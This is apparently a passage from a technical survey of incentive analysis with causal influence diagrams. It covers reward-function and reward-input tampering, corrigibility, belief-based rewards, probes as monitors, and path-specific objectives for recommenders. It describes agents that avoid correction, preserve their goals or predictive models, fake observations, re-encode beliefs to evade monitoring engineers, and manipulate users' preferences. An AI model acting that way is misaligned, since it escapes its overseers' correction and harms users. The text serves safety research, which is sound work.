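The change-blind agent tolerates correction but does not seek it. If the user had been standing on the long route, the agent would have taken the short one, missed the correction and gathered rocks. Everitt and Hutter call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A *strongly corrigible* agent also maintains the user's ability to make such updates and avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

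A change-blind agent can fail both extra requirements. In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. It can predict that a million diamonds will be plenty for its user and that any more will do harm. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function counts diamonds and its calculation leaves out the user's later change of mind.

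The agent is just as careless with its own parameters, and will walk across the tiles if they lie on the shortest path, even though this reverses its goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter had already found this pattern in 2016. They showed that self-modification is dangerous for "hedonistic" agents, which judge the future by whatever utility function they will have at that point. "Ignorant" agents risk modifying themselves out of indifference.

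Designers could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles. Everitt and Hutter consider it an open question whether designers can reliably write such penalties for messier environments.

### A diagram of the objective, not of the world

The two kinds of agent live in the same world, and one diagram describes it for both. Write $R_3^1$ for the reward at time 3 as judged by the parameters at time 1. The diagram contains the path

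$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

An early action changes the parameters, and the new parameters change what the agent does next and therefore how many rocks end up in the goal area. The change-aware agent plans with this diagram, and this causal path gives it an incentive to preserve its reward function, even though the new parameters never enter its evaluation directly.

For the change-blind agent, Everitt and Hutter draw a second diagram, in which $A_2$ also maximises reward as judged by $\Theta_1$. The new parameters are then useless to the agent at $A_2$, because they carry no information about what $A_2$ will do to the grid. The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ is therefore nonrequisite, like the arrow from gender in the grade predictor's diagram, and the analyst can delete it:

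$$A_1 \to \Theta_2, \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

No path now leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward, which is the basis for claiming that the agent has no incentive to tamper. But the diagram misdescribes the world, because the agent will in fact follow the new parameters when it chooses $A_2$. The claim is about the hypothetical objective that the agent maximises when it plans.

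On the short route, the change-blind agent scores −15 by its original reward function. If it took the same route but kept the parameters it would have had on the long one, it would gather rocks and score 30. Its action therefore has a large effect on its original objective through the parameters, but the agent doesn't take this effect into account when it chooses.

Incentive claims normally become more convincing as the agent becomes more capable, because they assume that it understands its situation and acts accordingly. The claim that this agent has no incentive to avoid correction instead requires it to keep planning with a mistaken belief. Everitt and Hutter use "belief" only for the model against which the agent optimises its actions, so it could predict the user's correction and still leave it out of its plans. But if training produced an agent that planned with everything it knew,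 the incentive to avoid correction would return.

Everitt and Hutter therefore warn designers not to let an agent learn the change-aware model by accident, and suggest that the training algorithm may determine which model it learns. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action that now looks best, so it may be change-blind by nature. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it may be change-aware. The same difference matters for agents that people can interrupt. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) presents practical algorithms based on the older idea of judging changes by the current objective. Like Q-learning, these algorithms can learn from behaviour other than their own current policy.

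Deleting an arrow also weakens what the diagram can prove. As in the gender example, it proves only that some optimal plan ignores the new parameters, not that every optimal plan does. The code of the change-blind algorithm in the 2019 paper supports a stronger claim than the diagram does. The algorithm simulates future states, scores them with today's parameters and never calculates future parameters, so no plan can gain anything by changing them.

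### Three assumptions about the reward function

The change-blind agent's lack of an incentive depends on three assumptions, which the revised paper states explicitly. Each excludes an arrow or dependence that would give the agent a reason to care about its future parameters.

The reward function has to be private, so that nothing in the environment responds to it except the agent's own choices. Everitt and Hutter point to research on games between programs that can read each other's source code, where changing one's own reward function can be essential to making a good contract. On the grid, imagine a neighbour who delivers rocks to the goal area, but only for agents whose program does not reward rocks. An agent that wants rocks would then gain by flipping its rock parameter:

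$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

This path does not pass through any of the agent's later actions, so it remains in the diagram even if the agent ignores how its own behaviour will change.

The reward function must also be uninformative about the world. Suppose that the user can see behind a wall and sets the rock parameter to +1 only if there are rocks there. The agent can then infer from a setting of +1 that there are rocks behind the wall. The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ becomes requisite, so the analyst cannot delete it, and the path through $A_2$ remains. The agent would have a reason to provoke an update because it wants to know what the user saw, not because it prefers one setting to another.

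Finally, the reward function must be state-based, which means that it scores the grid and not the parameters. If it awards points for the parameters themselves, there is a direct path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2^1.$$

This restricts how designers can make the agent more careful about the tiles. A penalty for standing on a parameter tile is acceptable, because the agent's position is part of the state. A penalty for having different parameters from yesterday's breaks the assumption, though it looks like a more direct way to discourage tampering. The agent would try to avoid every change to its parameters, including the user's corrections.

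### Learning what the user intended

A change-blind agent optimizes whatever reward function is in place, so someone has to supply the right one. Designers often do this with feedback from people, which makes another kind of tampering possible. In another version of the grid, the agent can visit an expert, who truthfully reports what the user wants, or a fool, who approves of everything. If the reward model takes the answer at face value, a standard agent gets the most reward by asking the fool and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

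Everitt and Hutter work through a simplified case in which the agent takes two actions. The user wants diamonds, and the expert says so at the start. The agent can gather a rock with certainty or a diamond with probability 0.25, and it receives 1 point if what it gathers matches the latest feedback. In this version, the fool always says "rock". Two attempts at a diamond have an expected value of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points. Visiting the fool and then gathering a rock is worth 1 point to a standard agent, so it visits the fool. A change-blind agent judges the same plan by the expert's original feedback, so it values the plan at 0 and looks for diamonds.

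If the expert and the fool instead chase the agent around the grid to give their opinions, a change-aware agent runs from both. Once one of them has caught it, it runs only from the other. A change-blind agent runs from neither, so it ends up with the right goal only if it is more likely to meet the expert.

*Direct learning*, which the 2019 paper calls uninfluenceable reward modelling, avoids leaving this to chance. The agent's utility depends on the intended reward function itself, $\Theta_*$, which the agent never observes. The feedback $D$ is only evidence about it:

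$$\Theta_* \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3, \qquad \Theta_* \to R_3.$$

The agent can affect the feedback but not the intended reward function. Nor can it plan to talk itself into a more convenient belief. If it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then under every policy $\pi$ the belief it expects to hold later equals the one it holds now:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) \mid \pi\big] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

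An agent that gives rocks and diamonds a 50% chance each learns nothing from the fool, so its estimate stays at 50%. Visiting the expert will make it certain of one or the other, but it considers both results equally likely, so the average of its possible estimates after the visit is also 50%.

The feedback still lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward, but every such path passes through another of the agent's actions. The agent's only reason to influence the feedback is therefore to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome because it gives the agent a reason to preserve the user's ability to correct it.

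The strength of the incentive depends on the numbers. Suppose the agent in the simplified case starts without feedback, so each attempt to gather a rock is worth 0.5 points on average. After it asks the expert, each attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 points, but asking uses up an action. With five actions, both plans are worth 2.5 points, so the agent gains by asking only if it has at least six.

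The weak point is the rule for how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and what the agent has done. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn this rule from data, and the designers have to supply it. Suppose they treat the fool as being as reliable as the expert. The agent will then consult whichever is nearer. If the fool is nearer, the agent hears "rock", becomes certain that the user wants rocks, and gathers them, although the user wants diamonds. By the agent's own model, the equation above still holds and there is no incentive to tamper, but the user gets the same result as if the agent had tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent change-blind about this rule, so that it will at least let people correct it.

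A *counterfactual reward function* needs less from the rule. The designers choose a policy that they know to be safe, and the agent serves the reward function that a naive reward model would have inferred if the agent had followed that policy from the start. On the grid, the safe policy might stay in the left half, where it can meet only the expert. The agent's real actions cannot change what the expert would have said in that case:

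$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \leftarrow \tilde{D}_2,$$

where $\tilde{D}_2$ is the hypothetical feedback. Real feedback matters only as a clue to the hypothetical feedback, so this agent also has an incentive to seek information and none to distort it. The reward model can take the hypothetical feedback at face value because a safe policy would have produced it. In exchange, the designers need a causal model that is good enough to answer such questions. (The method is an early relative of path-specific objectives, which also let an agent pursue its utility along some paths but not others.)

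Neither design stops an agent from falsifying what its reward function sees, which calls for a different remedy.

### From one decision to several

All the agents in this section act more than once, but the theorem about control incentives covers only diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and Hutter take their method from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), whose subtitle limits it to "single action settings". In their extension, an agent may want to influence a variable that lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to the agent's utility. The agent wants only better information if every path from the variable to utility passes through another of its actions. If some path avoids them, the agent wants control, which Everitt and Hutter call a tampering incentive. Before applying these rules, the analyst deletes any arrow that carries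 useless information to a decision.

Under these rules, paths through the actions of *other* agents count as control. The result for the change-aware agent depends on this, because its path runs from $\Theta_2$ through $A_2$. If $A_2$ belonged to the same agent, the rules would give only an incentive for information. Everitt and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate agent, since each may maximise a different reward function, so they find an incentive for control. The example of the agent that takes the long way round to avoid the user suggests that this treatment is right. However, it is supported only by argument and example, and nobody has proved the rules complete for diagrams with several decisions or several agents.

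One half of the original theorem still holds when the agent makes several decisions. Suppose no directed path leads from any of the agent's actions through $X$ to its utility. If we fix arbitrary rules for all the decisions but one, we can treat those decisions as ordinary variables. There is still no such path, so the single-decision proof applies to the remaining decision.

The same device can also reveal incentives. If we fix the change-aware agent's later behaviour, $A_2$ becomes an ordinary variable that responds to $\Theta_2$. By the original theorem, the diagram then admits a control incentive on $\Theta_2$. *MONA* also reaches its result by applying the theorem separately to each of the agent's actions. This method shows that the diagram of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent admits an incentive on the state and reward at every later step.

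The alternative, treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, does not work for agents that use current-reward-function optimisation, because it requires one utility for the entire episode and these agents' utility changes whenever the parameters do.

The firmest results for diagrams with several decisions are about the value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the first complete criterion for when information has value in such diagrams, provided they are soluble. A diagram is *soluble* if the agent can always find the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones, as when it remembers everything it has seen and done. The analyst deletes nonrequisite arrows one by one until no nonrequisite arrows are left, since each deletion can make another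 arrow nonrequisite. An arrow from an ordinary variable to a decision remains if and only if the information has positive value in some model with the original graph.

The "if" half is much harder to prove than for a single decision, because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose an agent sees a coin before each of two decisions, and gets a point if the second decision names the coin correctly. It gains nothing by seeing the coin before the first decision. To give that early look a value, van Merwijk and colleagues construct a model with a hidden string of bits. The first decision determines which bit the agent sees before the second, and the second has to name a bit's position and value. The position reveals what the first decision was, so the utility can depend on whether that decision matched the coin.

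van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a form of direct learning in which a robot infers a person's goals from the person's actions. Observing those actions can have positive value, which makes precise an earlier claim that the robot is "incentivised to learn". They leave control incentives and response incentives to future work.

Even the problem of determining which information is valuable to an agent is only partly solved if the agent forgets. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) considers an agent that sees how a coin landed, makes a decision, and then has to report the result when it can see only that earlier decision. The agent can succeed every time by recording the result in its first decision, but if it cannot see that decision later, it succeeds half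 the time. A graphical criterion by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim can be used to prove that some information is worthless in diagrams where the agent forgets. Carey and colleagues proved that one of the criterion's conditions is necessary, but whether the whole criterion is complete remains open.

An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to obtain an outcome only if a path leads from one of its decisions through the variable to the outcome, and the information arriving along that path is useful at each later decision on it. The change-blind agent's hypothetical diagram does not meet this condition, because the new parameters give the agent no useful information at $A_2$. A forgetful agent's diagram might meet it. If the agent could not remember where it had left the diamond, it could flip a parameter tile as a reminder. It would then have a reason to change its reward function,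 even though it did not care what the function rewarded.

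## An agent that can falsify what its reward function sees

Current-reward-function optimisation removes an agent's reason to edit the program that computes its reward, but not its reason to interfere with the data the program receives. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and Hutter, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reward function is intact and gives the right score for the position the receiver reports. This is *reward-input tampering*, in which an agent inappropriately influences the information its reward function receives about the world.

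Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models an extreme case, in which a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent alters each observation according to a program the agent writes. Since the reward is part of the observation, a reinforcement learning agent can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that would average a reward of $\bar{r}$ without the box will start using it, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar{r})$ to the box's existence. For an agent that averages 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. They note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the origin of current-reward-function optimisation, would use the box too.

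### Pictures taped to the lens

Everitt and Hutter's second grid contains a milder version of the problem. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward function gives reward for each diamond in the latest observation of the goal area. Stepping on one tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like small pictures taped to the camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The grid has only one real diamond, and the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

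Let $S_2$ be the features of the world that matter to the task, here the positions of the diamonds and rocks. Let $\Theta^O_2$ be the observation process, which determines how those features appear in the observation $O_2$. The agent's first action can raise its reward along two paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The designers want the agent to use the path through $S_2$, by moving diamonds. There is also a path through $\Theta^O_2$, so the diagram admits an incentive to tamper with the reward function's input.

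Evaluating future states with the current reward function does not help, because that function also rewards a picture of a diamond. Designers also cannot easily use the current observation process to evaluate future states, because its input is the world itself, which makes it much harder to query about imagined states than a reward function.

Reward-input tampering also differs from most exploitation of badly written reward functions. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and so learns to turn in circles. The robot's sensors are accurate, and the fault is in its reward function. Everitt and Hutter treat reward-input tampering as the special case of such exploitation in which the agent gives the reward function false input.

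On this grid, tampering has a drawback because the pictures also block the agent's own view. The path $O_2 \to A_2 \to R_3$ gives the agent a reason to keep its observations informative. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that camera and still see where it was going, so the net incentive to tamper would be stronger.

### Where the observation process begins

As with the reward function's parameters, the analyst has to decide what belongs to $S_2$ and what belongs to $\Theta^O_2$. Suppose the agent cannot tape anything to the lens but can prop a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera. If the analyst keeps the split above, the photograph counts as part of the observation process because it changes how the real diamonds appear, and the diagram admits an incentive to tamper.

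Another analyst lets the state include every object in the room. The photograph is then part of $S_2$, and the observation process is only the camera's optics, which show whatever is in front of the lens. The photograph produces reward along the same path as a real diamond. Since the agent cannot alter the optics, no path leads from its action to $\Theta^O_2$, and the graphical criterion proves that there is no control incentive on the observation process, even though the agent still props up the photograph.

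Both diagrams describe the room correctly. To avoid the second verdict, Everitt and Hutter define tampering by how observations relate to the task-relevant features rather than to the full state. They also allow an intended range of variation, since an agent changes this relationship even by turning its head. Designers have to set that range, and some cases are hard to classify. If the reward function deducted a point for each rock in view, an agent could gain by always facing away from the rocks. The agent would only have turned its head, but this would hide the rocks from the reward function as completely as covering them up.

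A footnote in the paper suggests a loose causal test: change a task-relevant feature and see whether the reward function's input changes. If someone moves a real diamond and the input stays the same, something is blocking the view, such as tape or a photograph. The test does not depend on where the analyst puts the photograph in the diagram, but someone still has to decide that diamonds are relevant to the task.

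### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t; \Theta^R_t).$$

Everitt and Hutter claim that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids reward-input tampering. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each history, so the history shows whether the agent has followed it. The reward function gives reward as long as the agent follows the policy and stops when the agent departs from it. On the grid, it rewards an agent that takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. An agent that goes to fetch fake diamonds gets no reward, even if the camera shows many diamonds.

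To write this reward function, the designers must already know a policy that performs the task, and it would be easier to program the agent with that policy directly. They would rather have a reward function that detects when the task is complete and lets the agent find a good way to do it. The claim does not show how to build such a reward function.

This remedy removes the incentive to tamper with the observations through the particular reward function that the designers chose, which the diagram does not show. The reward still depends on the observations, so the path through $\Theta^O_2$ remains in the diagram, and the argument therefore differs from a proof that relies on a missing path. The remedy does not prevent reward function tampering, since the original function cannot penalise an agent that has already replaced it.

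### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes basing the reward on the agent's model of the world. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfies him. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows films are make-believe.

Hibbard's main example is an agent that earns 1 point each time it correctly names the value of a hidden on-off variable. The variable is one of three that follow a regular sequence, with a 1% chance of a random disturbance at each step. The agent normally observes the other two, but it can replace its observations with any values. False observations would not improve its guesses, and they would hide the disturbances. After 50 steps without looking, the chance that no disturbance has occurred is only about 0.6,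 so the agent keeps its observations accurate. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world the agent would eventually have no need to look. He also notes that he has shown his main finding only for examples, not for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and Hutter put the idea into a diagram. An agent that plans with a predictive model $\Theta^{PM}$ can summarise its history in a belief state $B_t$, which might be a probability distribution over possible states or the internal state of a neural network. It computes each new belief state from the old one, its last action and its latest observation. The reward function receives the belief state instead of the observation:

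$$R_t = R(B_t; \Theta^R).$$

Suppose the reward is the probability that the agent assigns to a real diamond being in the goal area. The agent knows the area is empty, so its reward is 0. If it tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens, it sees a diamond there, but the probability stays at 0 because it remembers taping the picture and knows the picture would look the same whether or not a real diamond was there. If the agent pushes the real diamond in and watches it arrive, the probability rises to 1. This holds whether an analyst assigns the picture to the state or to the observation process, because the reward depends only on what the agent believes about diamonds.

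The diagram alone does not prove this, since it still contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2.$$

Some influence along this path is welcome, because an agent with a covered lens may need to clear it to be sure where the diamond is. The agent avoids false reward along this path only if the predictive model correctly accounts for the tape. An agent that mistook the picture tile for a source of real diamonds would go straight to it.

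### When the predictive model changes

Belief-based rewards create a new target for tampering. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model may encode this belief as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that returns the first number gives 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other. If the agent switches models, the same reward function rewards the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Ordinary further training could cause such a switch.

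As with changes to the reward function, the result depends on whether the agent plans for the change. A change-aware agent has a path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3,$$

where the superscript 1 marks beliefs and rewards as judged by the agent at time 1. It may therefore want to preserve its predictive model, and could resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate. It would not need to resist if the designers updated the reward function to match.

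If a change-blind agent also assumes that its later actions will not use future models as information, no path leads from $\Theta^{PM}_2$ to its reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence the model. Everitt and Hutter also require that the implemented reward function be fixed and that the predictive model be private, as the reward function had to be.

Safety monitoring could easily break the privacy condition. If engineers inspect an agent's beliefs and shut it down when they find something alarming, the predictive model affects the world through the engineers. Even a change-blind agent could then gain by changing how it encodes its beliefs.

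### Reading the belief state

Everitt and Hutter conclude that this result does solve reward-input tampering, but only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Suppose the reward function reads a part of the network that is active when the agent believes its view contains a diamond. This gives the same answers as the belief that there is a diamond in the goal area, unless the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens. Then the reward function rewards the picture again. The diagram is the same whichever belief the reward function reads, as it was for the recommender's two click models.

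The belief state must also contain information about real diamonds. A model trained to predict observations needs to distinguish real diamonds from fake ones only if some future observation could reveal the difference. On the grid, the agent can reveal it by clearing its lens. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict every observation without keeping track of real diamonds.

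Hibbard had already noted part of the difficulty. Designers have to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the reward function must later find the part of the model that matches their specification, which may not exist. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets this problem aside by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables.

### How well current methods read beliefs

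Researchers often read a language model's beliefs with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes that separate true statements from false ones. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those trained on ordinary truths, such as facts and logical inferences, scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. The activations therefore contained the information, but finding it required labelled examples of the kind of falsehood that the earlier probes had missed.

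The reversal of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ also has a close parallel in practice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements are nearly perfect from the model's fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they score close to 0 on negated statements, labelling true ones false and false ones true. The problem goes away in middle layers. Ying and colleagues found that post-training also reduced transfer from ordinary truths to sycophantic answers, from 0.74 to 0.62, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

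*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a failure much like the reward function that treats a view of a diamond as a diamond. If researchers fit a probe only to examples where the model follows its instructions, the probe cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even though another probe could recover the truth from the same activations.

Asking the model is simpler, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes inferred hidden facts about games more accurately than the model's own statements in four of five cases. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead inferred a model's belief from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of that belief's power to predict the other responses. But this method would miss a belief that never showed up in the responses, and neither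 result shows what happens once a model earns reward for its statements. (Training a system to report its beliefs honestly is a separate problem.)

Tools that describe activations in words are not yet a reliable way to find out what an agent believes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which such descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can be specific enough to identify a belief state and still misdescribe the belief.

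*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working belief-based reward. They trained the language model Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own factual errors. Probes supplied the main part of the reward by estimating from activations whether each correction had succeeded. The complete system, which also monitored the model's text and chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, made 58% fewer false claims. Ten of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.

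The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change how the beliefs behind the reward were encoded. The drawback is that the reward reflects the original model's beliefs and misses anything the trained model has learned since. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, but they say that further optimisation might change this.

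Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, examined that risk across several kinds of training. The probe's reliability depended on whether the training algorithm could lower its score by directly adjusting the activations it reads. The original probe stayed largely reliable when they blocked this route. In an experiment on reward hacking that left the route open, the probe became much less reliable even though the unwanted behaviour declined. A new probe fitted to the trained model could usually detect the concept again.

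A change-blind agent has no reason to alter its predictive model, but a training algorithm can alter it without the agent choosing anything, and incentive analysis does not cover this kind of change. Fel and colleagues call the result "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" to avoid attributing an intention to the algorithm. Engineers can repair the reward function by fitting a new probe, but they need examples for which they already know the correct reading.

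## A recommender trained to ignore its effect on users' preferences

AI systems can influence things that have no agreed correct value. A recommender, for example, may change its users' political opinions, but few people would trust its designers to write a reward function for opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt suggest leaving the correct value undecided and training the agent so that it gains nothing by changing opinions in any direction.

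### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle (designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). They call the rest *robust*.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. People may think it wrong for a company to rank its users' opinions. The law may forbid rewarding the agent for the state, since an agent that deliberately moves a market price may be manipulating the market. The reward may be impossible to enforce, because an agent that can rewrite its reward function can also remove the penalty for rewriting it. Or designers may want the agent to keep to a role, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

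Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough, as the recommender rewarded for clicks showed.

### The person on the path

In a small test environment that illustrates the proposal, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The delicate state is the person's position, which the agent can change by pushing them into a river. The push earns no reward itself but clears the short path.

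A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a corrected score, which the agent never sees, by subtracting 11 for barging. The standard agent's corrected score is −1.

Their own agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1 on both scores. (Strictly, the payoffs leave a tie, because an agent that barged first could still take the long path for 1 point. Any small cost for delay would break it. The training gives the agent no reason to barge, but no reason to avoid barging either.)

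The agent still responds to where the person is. In a second version, it takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. When that happens, the person is already in the river, so the agent plans from there and takes the short path. On average it earns 1.43, or 0.9 on the corrected score. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, since an agent that never used the short path would do worse. But the agent would have no reason to help the person out of the river.

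### The objective

Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be the delicate variables, $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. Up to a constant, the *path-specific objective* is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the utility the agent would get if it took action $a$ but the delicate variables evolved as they would have after $\bar a$. It is a nested counterfactual, like the one in the definition of a control incentive. In the click example, the polarising post gets a value of 0.3, the click rate of a reader whose opinion the post has not changed.

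The objective builds on Pearl's *path-specific effects*, which measure the part of an action's effect that passes along chosen arrows. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into the later delicate state, $\mathbf{Z}$, from the agent's actions and from the robust state. No directed path then leads from the action to $\mathbf{Z}$, so the graphical criterion rules out a control incentive on $\mathbf{Z}$. As with the change-blind agent, the edited diagram describes the objective rather than the world, where the agent's actions still affect $\mathbf{Z}$.

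### Why experiments cannot settle its value

Experiments cannot in general determine the value of this objective, except for effects within a single time step. Farquhar and colleagues base this claim on a theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. The difficulty arises when the action affects a variable that then affects utility along two paths, one that the designers kept and one that they cut. (The paper's statement of this condition contains an extra "not".) The robust state just after the first action is such a variable, because it affects reward both directly and through the later delicate state.

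An invented example shows why this is a problem. A news site has an old homepage and a new one. On either page, half the readers choose an article about sport and half choose one about politics. The topic they read about becomes their favourite, and they return the next day if their favourite topic matches what they read. Everyone therefore returns, whichever homepage the site uses.

The site treats favourite topics as delicate, so to evaluate the new homepage it has to combine what a reader would read there with the favourite topic the same reader would have developed on the old homepage. If each reader would choose the same topic on both pages, what they read matches their favourite topic, everyone returns, and the objective is 1. If each reader would switch topics, nobody returns and the objective is 0. No experiment can distinguish the two cases, because none can show the same reader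 both pages for the first time.

In a simulator, designers know all the functions and can replay the same random events with a different action, but elsewhere they need further assumptions. Carey points to one set of assumptions under which an analyst can infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual changes in behaviour, and then infer which clicks the user would have made with other opinions.

### Three ways to fill in the missing state

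Designers also have to decide how the delicate state would have evolved without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen under a policy that the designers trust. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself.
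- A *fixed state* keeps the delicate variables at their current values, which is reasonable if they would change little anyway.

The estimate of users' preferences must not depend on anything downstream of the action. Meeting this condition removes the control incentive from the training objective, even if the estimate is inaccurate. With an inaccurate estimate, though, the agent learns to serve preferences that nobody has.

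### Drifting tastes

The second test uses a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). There are 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A click earns the recommender 1 point and makes that type of user visit more often. Every article also makes the users who see it slightly more interested in its topic, whether or not they click.

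A population of neural networks learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection can favour networks that have made their users more predictable, even if each network is trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and they warn that changing the training method can reveal it.

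Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which networks to copy. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they reasoned that a platform may fairly win loyalty with good service. The policy baseline recommended articles at random. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user type's preference for its favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

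Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three methods reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training, and loyalty changed just as much. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to different groups of users at every step, did worse. It slowed drift at first but eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

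Preferences still drifted under every method, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive to change preferences therefore eliminated only part of the drift.

### Stability

The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The simulated users' preferences are not stable, because ordinary good recommendations are enough to change them.

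Although one harmful example proves that a state is unstable, nobody has a comparable way to prove stability. By definition, a manipulable state is unstable under some behaviour, so any claim that it is stable depends on what the agent is likely to do. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions users expressed. It also cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised. Neither study separates deliberate influence from side effects, but the second suggests that political views are not very robust to Facebook's influence.

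Instability is most worrying when the harmful action is also the best one for other reasons. Suppose moderate readers in the click example clicked on the polarising post 55% of the time and the neutral one 50% of the time. A recommender with a path-specific objective would then show the polarising post even though it gained nothing from changing readers' preferences, and half the post's readers would still become extreme.

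### Side effects and impact incentives

The readers' new opinions would be a *side effect*, an effect on a variable that is not a means to utility. Carey's *impact incentive* includes side effects, which control incentives ignore. There is an impact incentive on $X$, relative to a baseline policy $\pi'$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})\big] > c,$$

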